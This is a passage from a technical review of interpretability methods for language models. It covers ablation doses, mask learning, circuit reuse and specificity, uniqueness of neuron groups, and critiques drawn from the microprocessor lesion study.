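which is 25 times as far from the midpoint as either natural activation. For the input with the activation 2.4, the contrast has the opposite sign and the dose is +25. The same zero therefore reverses the unit's signal on one input and greatly exaggerates it on the other. A smaller contrast makes the dose larger still. With activations of 2.51 and 2.49, zero ablation would be a dose of −250.

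Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. The average over a dataset may be close to the typical midpoint but far from the midpoint of a particular pair. When two of the name movers in GPT-2 small were mean-ablated, the median dose was about 0 for both, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of the pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

### A straight line through the doses

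In the main experiment, four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified simple statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the effect on the classification.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt, with the core unit changed there by the same rule, and recorded how far the logit margin fell. Within the natural range of activations, from −1 to 1, they found an approximately straight line:

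$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the unit's contribution, $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution at the midpoint, where the dose is 0, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and a midpoint contribution of −0.33. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, the fitted line gives −1.06, so the neuron pushes the model away from the right verdict. At a dose of −1 it gives 0.40, so the neuron pushes the model towards that verdict. Someone who saw only these two values could easily conclude that the neuron's effect had reversed to compensate for the damage.

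The researchers call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Of 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The other 13 had slopes near zero or narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The 81 units were single neurons or directions computed from the weights. The researchers selected them because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among units in general.

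They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual rather than a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear, because any smooth curve would do well at doses between the fitted ones. A quadratic curve predicted the new doses considerably better, although its curvature was small. Beyond −1 the response levelled off and the lines no longer fitted, so the law cannot predict the effect of a zero ablation at a dose of −25.

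The second test used the indirect-object circuit. The researchers changed the dose of two name movers in layer 9 and measured ten known heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. A negative name mover had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by a backup head at −0.13. Two other backup heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Most of the coupling on this task therefore comes from a head that stops suppressing the right name, which fits the toy model's erasure case better than its backup case. The tenth head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers controlled the first negative name mover together with the core.

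These results changed when the researchers left out the measurement of the intact model (a dose of 1). Two of the seven heads no longer qualified, and one head that the core cannot reach appeared to follow the law.

The experiments support a standing relationship between units more firmly than they support standing opposition in every case, so the word "counterweight" may not fit every unit. For example, a unit with a midpoint contribution of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.1 at a dose of 0 and 0.2 at a dose of −1. It would look just like a backup unit, and it opposes nothing before the ablation.

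The account must also fit the earlier finding about normalisation. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked here, far below the roughly 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures measure different quantities. Ablating a whole head usually shrinks the residual stream, but swapping a unit's signal for the opposite one need not.

The evidence covers one kind of verdict, read from a single token, and one well-known circuit. It doesn't show how units compensate when a model writes a long answer. The practical advice for a researcher planning an ablation is to test several values within the unit's natural range, rather than rely on a single deletion, and to report the dose for each pair.

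### Ablating in sequence and sharing the credit

Conditional ablation finds backups with less computation than testing every pair. The researcher removes the most important units first, then measures each remaining unit again in the damaged network. In the OR network, the second unit scores 0 in the intact network and 1 after the first unit is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites recent work by Gong and colleagues that uses this increase in score to identify backup components. The result depends on which units are removed first, and each further removal takes the network further from its normal activity, so a backup found this way still needs checking in the intact model.

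Path patching measures a head's direct contribution by holding other heads at their original values, so that they can't compensate. In the example from Rushing and Nanda, it would attribute about 0.5 to the head, while ordinary ablation gives 0.2. The path-patching figure better describes the head's part in the intact computation, while the ablation figure better predicts what happens without the head. Reporting both shows how much the model compensated.

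A complete account of joint effects would require testing every subset of units. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets. That means 4,096 subsets for 12 neurons and just over a million for the 20 neurons in the digit classifier's first layer. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, far more than any computer could test.

Shapley values reduce all these subsets to one number per unit. If $N$ is the full set of units and $v(T)$ is the output measure when only the units in $T$ are left intact, the value of unit $i$ is

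$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\Big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $T$ come before unit $i$ in a random order. Researchers can estimate the sum by drawing random orders, each of which takes about $n$ runs on each input. Neuron Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2020, needs fewer runs because it stops an order once too few units are left for the network to work, and uses most of the runs on units whose rank is still uncertain.

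Shapley values are safer than single ablation for finding units that could matter, because they give some credit to each unit in a redundant pair. They are less useful for deciding which units to delete. Each unit scores 0.5 in both the OR network, where either one can be removed without loss, and the AND network, where both are needed.

### Learning which units to keep

Mask learning searches for a good set of units directly. Each unit gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, its mask, which mixes its own activation with a replacement:

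$$h^{*} = \alpha\,h + (1 - \alpha)\,h'$$

A unit works normally when its mask is 1, and a mask of 0 replaces its activation with $h'$, its activation on a second prompt, which is activation patching. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed. Each mask's gradient depends on which other units are patched at the time, so the search can take joint effects into account.

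Older methods add a penalty to the training loss that pushes masks towards 0. The strength of the penalty is hard to set, training can be unstable, and a circuit of a different size usually needs another training run. Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues that leads the *MIB* ranking, has no such penalty. It learns one score $s_i$ for each unit and varies the size of the circuit during training. At each step, the program:

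1. picks a random size $k$, between 1 and one less than the number of units, and a pair of prompts;
2. sets the masks to $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes the masks add up to $k$;
3. runs the model on the first prompt, mixing in activations from the second according to the masks;
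4. computes a loss that is low when the model still gives the first prompt's answer;
5. runs a backward pass and adjusts the scores to lower that loss.

Suppose four units have scores of 2, 0, 0 and −2. For $k = 2$ the constant is 0 and the masks are 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.12. For $k = 1$ the constant is about −1.53 and the masks are 0.62, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.03. The ranking stays the same at every size and each mask rises with $k$, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones. This is why the method is named after Russian nesting dolls. After training, a circuit of size $k$ consists of the top $k$ units, with the others fully replaced.

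The first step of training is very close to a gradient score. All the scores start at zero, so every mask equals $k/n$ and every unit is the same fraction of the way between its two activations. The gradient with respect to a unit's score is then proportional to the gradient with respect to its activation at that point times the difference between its two activations, minus the average of this product over all units. Because $k$ is random, averaging over many such steps covers the whole path from one prompt to the other. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores after one step of plain gradient descent are, on average, a centred form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because the masks are no longer equal, and the program tests each unit alongside the units that currently rank highest.

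Matryoshka Attribution trains its scores to raise the logit difference, and *MIB*'s measure is based on that same difference, so the method's very high benchmark score of 5.6 partly reflects what the training optimised. This is a reason not to take the result at face value, in addition to the flaws that Arora and colleagues found in the measure.

Arora and colleagues propose a second measure, compactness. For each circuit size, they record how often the circuit ranks the original prompt's answer above the second prompt's answer. They average these results over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more influence. Each ranking counts only as right or wrong, so exaggerating the logit difference doesn't raise the score. The method's lead mostly disappears on this measure, and it does either better than integrated gradients or slightly worse, depending on the units. Choosing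 small values of $k$ more often during training puts the method ahead on compactness but somewhat lowers its score on the original measure.

Arora and colleagues trained two older mask methods repeatedly to cover the range of circuit sizes. This took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution, and neither method matched it on both measures.

A ranking of units still cannot express every joint effect. The two units in the OR network are interchangeable, as are the two in the AND network, so the networks cannot be distinguished by ranking their units. They can be distinguished by measuring the performance of circuits of different sizes, because keeping one unit is enough to preserve the OR network's output but has no benefit in the AND network.

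Nested circuits cannot always include the best circuit of every size. Suppose unit A alone recovers 60% of a behaviour, while B and C recover all of it together and none of it separately. The best circuit of one unit is A and the best circuit of two is B and C, so no single ranking of units can produce both. This may be uncommon in practice. Arora and colleagues found that the two older methods chose nearly nested circuits, even though they were free to choose unrelated ones at each size.

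## Testing whether a finding holds on other inputs and tasks

A circuit can score very well on faithfulness and completeness and still explain poorly how a model does a task. Both measures are averages over one collection of prompts, so they do not show whether the same units matter on each prompt, what else the model uses those units for, or whether a different set of units would have done as well. Four further checks cover these gaps.

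- Consistency: do the same units matter on most individual examples of the task?
- Specificity: does ablating the set harm this task more than ablating another task's set does?
- Uniqueness: is this the only set that produces the effect?
- Transfer: does the set have the same effect on prompts that played no part in choosing it?

A set of neurons can pass one check and fail another. For example, a layer that the model needs for every task passes the consistency check but fails the specificity check.

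### Consistency and specificity in six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured consistency and specificity in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the sentences about two names, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They scored components (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) and single MLP neurons separately, using both EAP-IG and RelP each time. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

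For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top 10% of units as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. Only A and B appear in at least half of them, so they form the task circuit. They make up two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so the average reuse is 56%.

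To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task, then subtracted the average drop on the same task from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 50 percentage points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 45 on average, the specificity gap is 5 points.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
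|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Components recur from one example to the next, but ablating another task's components does nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Few neurons recur across examples, yet ablating a task's own neurons does far more damage than ablating another task's. The gap in reuse widens when the task circuit is restricted to parts that appear in more of the examples' circuits. Mean component reuse under EAP-IG was still 38.5% when a component had to appear in every example's circuit, while neuron reuse was practically zero once the threshold reached 85% of examples.

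The neuron figures are low but above chance. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a reuse of 3.9% means about 900 of the 23,000 neurons in an example's circuit also belong to the task circuit. Many of the other 22,000 probably have scores too small to rank reliably, since Mishra found that single-neuron rankings hardly agreed between two halves of the same data. Neurons also recurred much less than components when Li and Subramani tried smaller circuits. But their smallest circuits held 1% of the units, or more than 2,000 neurons, while the circuit for subject-verb agreement described earlier needed only about 200, so the neurons that matter most may be more consistent across examples than these figures suggest.

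Units that recur are not necessarily important either. To test this, the researchers set the units in each task's circuit to zero and compared the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples with the loss from removing random units of the same number and type. On most tasks, removing the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more, and mean ablation led to the same conclusions. On Boolean logic, however, removing the circuit did little more harm than removing random units, although its components recurred reliably. Ablating the neuron circuit for the sentences about two names left accuracy on that task unchanged, which is unsurprising if attention heads perform most of the computation for it, as they do in GPT-2 small.

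### Why component circuits overlap

Li and Subramani traced the lack of specificity to overlap between circuits. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 for the EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks. Two circuits of 20 components with that index would share about 14, so ablating one circuit would also remove most of the other.

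Some of this overlap follows from the size of the units. In the two Gemma 2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, so a circuit with a tenth of the components has 23. If nearly all of those are MLP blocks, the circuit must include most of the model's MLP blocks, whatever the task. RelP circuits overlapped less, which fits their larger specificity gap.

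The components that two tasks did not share were mostly not specific to either task. Li and Subramani split each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task, then ablated each part separately. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Removing those exclusive to addition, however, eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so at least addition had task-specific components.

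In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and two attended to whichever words were relevant to the task.

Earlier researchers had often taken overlap as a sign that two tasks share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues (2024), for instance, found that the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. Li and Subramani object that components needed for every task would produce the same overlap, and they found heavy overlap even between addition and the science questions. They acknowledge that general-purpose components may still be worth studying, since a model that reuses the same steps in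 many tasks may generalise better.

Changing the scoring method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for one task had an index of 0.16. Which units appear in a published circuit therefore depends heavily on the scoring method. One method may rank units badly, or several different circuits may support the same behaviour.

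Sparse autoencoder features did not combine the advantages of the two kinds of unit. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with these features, the specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. The features recurred across examples only slightly more than neurons did.

### Eighteen neurons and a riddle

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. His preliminary estimate for the model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neurons do, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability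 research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one of the essay's demonstrations, which is a good test case for uniqueness and transfer. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had found in an attribution graph, the model instead answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was then 0.24, compared with 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons from the same layers.

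The riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to his father's killer, so the altered model seems to stop halfway. That fits the idea that the 18 neurons carry out the second step, but doesn't prove it. The smaller models Yavuz tested often gave halfway answers without any ablation, so general damage to the second step might have the same result. The published essay does not explain how Goodfire chose the number 18, how it removed the neurons, or whether removing fewer would have been enough.

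Yavuz examines these questions in a single-author preprint, using other neurons in models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the Goodfire example, but they show what such a demonstration can leave out.

### Twelve neurons that every question needs

Yavuz began with ten questions about capital cities, in which Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one, called the margin. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers, mostly by the effect of setting them to zero.

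These neurons passed several of the usual tests. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect of zeroing each subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' separate effects. Zeroing the neurons chosen on the original questions also cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values on other capital questions, and the margin stayed the same. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, much like the unit in the earlier example whose activation is always close to 2.5. Zero ablation removed a signal that the model depends on for all these questions, and there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about Paris or Stockholm.

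The random control could not reveal that the chosen neurons were unspecific, because it compares them with neurons that have much less effect. Transfer to new questions was also misleading. A constant signal has much the same effect on every question, so good transfer can be a sign that a group is unspecific. A content-matched control, which replaces the activations with values from other questions of the same type, exposed the problem.

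### Every subset of twelve neurons

For a closer parallel to the Goodfire example, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* and what is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Three small models answered about half of them correctly. Yavuz studied only questions on which the model also got both separate facts right and had a margin of at least 1. The margin here compares the right answer with the halfway answer, such as "Scar" with "Simba".

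For each question, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?") and chose the 12 neurons whose activations from that run most reduced the margin when substituted into the run on the full question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In the table, a drop of 1 means the right answer no longer scores higher than the halfway answer, and a larger drop means the halfway answer now scores higher.

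| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions studied | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions on which patching all 12 neurons flips the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Median relative drop on the original question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
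| Median relative drop on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer, but flipping one rarely required all 12 of the chosen neurons. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that was enough to flip the answer had 4 neurons in the Qwen model, 7 in Gemma and 8 in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip it alone. Yavuz identified these pairs of subsets from the margin and did not check them by having the model generate its answer.

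A group of neurons tends to look more unique when the model was more confident to begin with. Suppose removing each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, removing any six flips the answer, so either half of the group is enough. If the margin is 4.2, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Consistent with this, Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the margins varied with the questions and models.

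The content-matched control gave a mixed result this time. Copying the neurons' activations from a different two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%. The neurons carry something specific to the question, since values from another question do not work in their place. But much of the drop comes from disrupting the right answer, whether or not the new values favour "Simba". Patching from the matching first step lowered the logit of the right answer by a median of 3.7, but it also raised that of the halfway answer by 4.1.

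The neurons' effects transferred well to other wordings of the same question. The same neurons had little effect on a different question when they were patched with activations from that question's own first step, so they are not a general mechanism for the second step of a riddle. The neuron described earlier that could switch answers from a state's capital to the state itself worked on most of 50 questions, but all 50 had the same form. Yavuz's questions ask about capitals, languages, birthplaces and more, so a group of neurons that helps with one kind of question may have no role in another.

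These counts cover only the 12 chosen neurons, so a question without two separate subsets among them might have another subset elsewhere in the model. Yavuz chose the neurons partly by their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only together. Activations were changed only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz also used only one random group per question, so the control does not show how much random groups vary.

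### More than one valid circuit

Yavuz cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who tested more directly whether explanations are unique. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation of what a network had learned. Several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

Suppose a unit outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true", the unit computes AND. If 0 stands for "true", it computes OR, because its output is 0 whenever at least one input is 0. Ablation cannot show which description is right, since both fit the same numbers. A researcher would need evidence about what the values represent in the rest of the network.

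*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which Yavuz cites, describes different faithful circuits for the same task in large language models, so this ambiguity may not be limited to toy networks. In one very sparse circuit, no single connection was indispensable. The low overlap between EAP-IG and RelP circuits is consistent with a task having several faithful circuits, but Li and Subramani did not establish that both methods' circuits explained the same task equally well.

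### Groups found by their recurrence

Li and Subramani started with tasks and found that few neurons recurred. A team from Goodfire instead searched for neurons that do recur, without specifying any task. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov and colleagues applied the following procedure to Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They ran the model on 10 million prompts and, for each one, kept the five neurons per layer with the largest gradient times activation at the final token.
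2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. They divided the resulting network of links into groups, which they call communities, and set aside neurons that ranked highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.
4. They tested each group on other prompts by removing it from some of the layers it spans, and then by keeping it and removing almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers.

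A group of neurons passed the test on a prompt if removing it substantially changed the next-token probabilities and keeping it while removing other neurons largely preserved them. Removing all the neurons in the layers, except the always-active ones, also had to change the prediction. Otherwise, a group could appear sufficient only because the prediction did not need those layers.

One group of six neurons helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the next-token probabilities by a median Kullback-Leibler divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed little. Keeping only these six and four always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a median of 0.053. The full group from which the six came passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

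The model depends on the six neurons as a group but can do without any one of them. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts. With all six neurons in place, the mean divergence was 0.06, and it never rose above 0.07 when they removed one. One neuron from layer 14 recovered most of the group's effect by itself, but the others could make up for its absence. Removing it together with a neuron from layer 5 raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron raised it to 2.20. Other groups had less redundancy. In a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

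At least one group passed in at least one layer for 10.3% of the test prompts. Counting all of these prompts as explained is generous, because the researchers tried many groups and combinations of layers, and some would pass by chance. Shuffled groups passed on about 3% of prompts. When the researchers required one group to account for at least twelve layers, the share of prompts explained fell to 3.3%.

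The groups' behaviours also affect how these results compare with the reuse figures. A language model classified 42.3% of the groups as helping to complete common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing particular words. It classified only 3.7% as involved in retrieval or computation, which is closer to what Li and Subramani's tasks require. The method may miss groups for rarer behaviours, or for computations that involve several token positions, because it scores neurons only at the final position. The results show that reusable groups of neurons exist, but not how much of the model's behaviour they account for.

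### Neurons shared within a domain

A third possibility is that neurons are specific to a broad kind of problem instead of a single task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks fell into four domains that draw on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

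Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differed slightly and had different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching and kept the top 0.1% for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm given only these overlaps grouped the tasks roughly by the four domains.

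To test specificity, the researchers replaced one task's top neurons with their activations from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
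| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Weighting the four domains equally would give an average of about 19%. The difference between domains still appears in every row and in all six models, though it is small in absolute terms for social reasoning.

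Similar vocabulary could also explain why the neurons separate the three kinds of reasoning, since problems about people share words that problems about objects do not. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which cannot solve the reasoning tasks but does represent the meanings of the words. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They also controlled for the similarity of the prompts, and part of the pattern remained. The comparison with GPT-2 helps but does not isolate reasoning, because GPT-2 is a much weaker model in every respect.

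The title's larger claim, that models develop the brain's organisation, depends on how the researchers assigned tasks to domains. They acknowledge that many of these tasks have not been tested directly against brain activity. The ablation results do not depend on the title's claim.

### How the tests differ

The studies mean different things by "recurring neurons", so their findings need not conflict. Li and Subramani measured how much of one example's circuit recurs on other examples of the same task. Han and colleagues made one ranking for each task and compared the rankings between tasks, so a neuron could rank highly by mattering a great deal on some examples, even if it matters little on others. The neurons in the communities were selected because they recur, so some consistency is unsurprising. The important result is that the communities then passed causal tests on new prompts.

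| Study | How the researchers chose units | What they wrote in place of the activations | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Top 10% on each example, kept if present in half the examples | Zero, with the mean as a check | Examples of one task, and circuits of different tasks |
| Yavuz | 12 neurons for each question | Zero, the mean, or values from other questions | All subsets, other wordings and other questions |
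| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons that often rank highly together | Zero | New prompts, with and without the rest of the layers |
| Han and colleagues | Top 0.1% for each task | The value from the alternative prompt, with zero and the mean as checks | Tasks in the same domain and in other domains |

The values used to replace activations also matter. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used, would tend to exclude the nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in the capital questions. Shilov and colleagues scored neurons by gradient times activation and tested them by zero ablation, which could include such neurons. Excluding the neurons that were active on many kinds of prompt reduces that risk, but a neuron whose activation is constant on one kind of prompt could remain. Replacing a group's activations with those from another prompt of the same kind would test directly for such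 neurons.

### A checklist of controls

A researcher who claims that a set of units produces a behaviour can make the claim much easier to judge by reporting the following:

- The set's effect on new prompts, including both other wordings of the original questions and different questions of the same kind.
- The share of each example's top units that belongs to the set, together with the rule for including a unit.
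- The effects of many matched random sets.
- The effect of replacing the activations with values from other prompts for the same task.
- The damage that the set's removal does to unrelated tasks, and the damage that removing those tasks' sets does to this one.
- The smallest subset that produces the effect, and any separate subsets that also produce it.
- The overlap with a set found by a second scoring method, and the faithfulness of both sets on the same prompts.
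- The output measure before any ablation, since a small initial margin makes an answer easy to flip and alternative sets easy to find.

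## What importance scores leave unexplained

Even if a set of neurons passes every check on that list, a researcher knows only which neurons the model needs for a task, on which prompts, and how far other neurons can compensate for them. The checks don't show what the neurons compute or how their results combine into an answer. According to Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies a mechanism's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. Ablation gives direct evidence of the causal interactions but not of the organisation. On the account of causation they describe, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. Path patching is almost exactly this kind of intervention.

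Writers often hide this gap with verbs that sound explanatory. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, collects examples from neuroscience in which a circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "is involved in" a behaviour. Similarly, "this head mediates agreement" conveys no more than "removing this head impairs agreement", although it sounds like a further finding.

### Deleting transistors from a game console

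Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand completely. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of every transistor in the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari game console. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours to explain.

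The researchers disabled about 3,500 transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, which is ablation with "on" as the replacement value. They then checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
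| One game fails | 186 |

The processor has no parts for particular games, although the 186 transistors in the last row look specialised, some of them for Donkey Kong. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers (small stores inside the chip). A transistor in the adder helps with every addition in every program. Removing it stops a game from starting only if the game's start-up code depends on the sums that come out wrong.

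Jonas and Kording call the idea of game-specific transistors "grossly misleading", but some of the controls described earlier would not have ruled it out. Disabling any one of the 186 transistors stops one game and leaves the other two running, so each passes a test of specificity. Each would also pass a comparison with transistors chosen at random, most of which would not have this effect. Testing many more programs would probably have exposed the mistake, but it would still not have revealed that the processor fetches, decodes and executes instructions in a cycle.

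Other methods had similar limits. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Colin and colleagues used to find learned directions in image classifiers, reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but detecting them does not explain how the chip processes information.

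An earlier version of this complaint appears in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a fictional neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that those with faulty displays all have damaged video cards, so she learns that the card is necessary for the display, but not how it works.

### Better tasks and better parts

Krakauer and colleagues replied that the experiment should have started with the game. The "behaviour" it examined was ten seconds of a game starting up with nobody playing. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip meets those needs. Even a full record of the chip's activity during real play would not help much, they argue, because a researcher who did not know what the chip has to do could not tell which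 of its many patterns matter. Their reply accepts that lesions alone did not explain the chip, but disputes what researchers should do about it.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, starts from the parts instead. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn how it behaves, then test a handful together to recognise logic gates such as AND and OR, and eventually work up to an adder. With the wiring diagram, these pieces might combine into the hierarchy that engineers use. Jonas and Kording had already conceded much of this, writing that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them.

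Suppose an engineer suspects that a certain transistor supplies the carry into the fours column of a binary adder. If so, forcing the carry on should turn 1 + 2 into 7, because the adder now adds an extra 4. It should leave 3 + 3 = 6 alone, because that sum already carries into the fours column. The engineer can check both predictions in any program that adds. Jonas and Kording made the same physical intervention, but here the result is evidence about what the transistor does, not only about whether a game needs it.

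Artificial networks meet part of Benster's requirements, since a researcher can set any activation to any value and choose any input. But Benster also points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are. Nobody knows what a trained network's modules are either, as a neuron may be polysemantic and an attention head may serve many tasks.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* that the best level of detail even differs between models. They gave five language models a short record of a website and its IP address and asked for one of the two. Using ablation, patching and several controls, they narrowed the search to between one and nine attention heads per model. A simple classifier trained on these heads' outputs recognised such requests with 99.5 to 100% accuracy. On an independent dataset, it still ranked a network record above an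 unrelated question at least 97.1% of the time.

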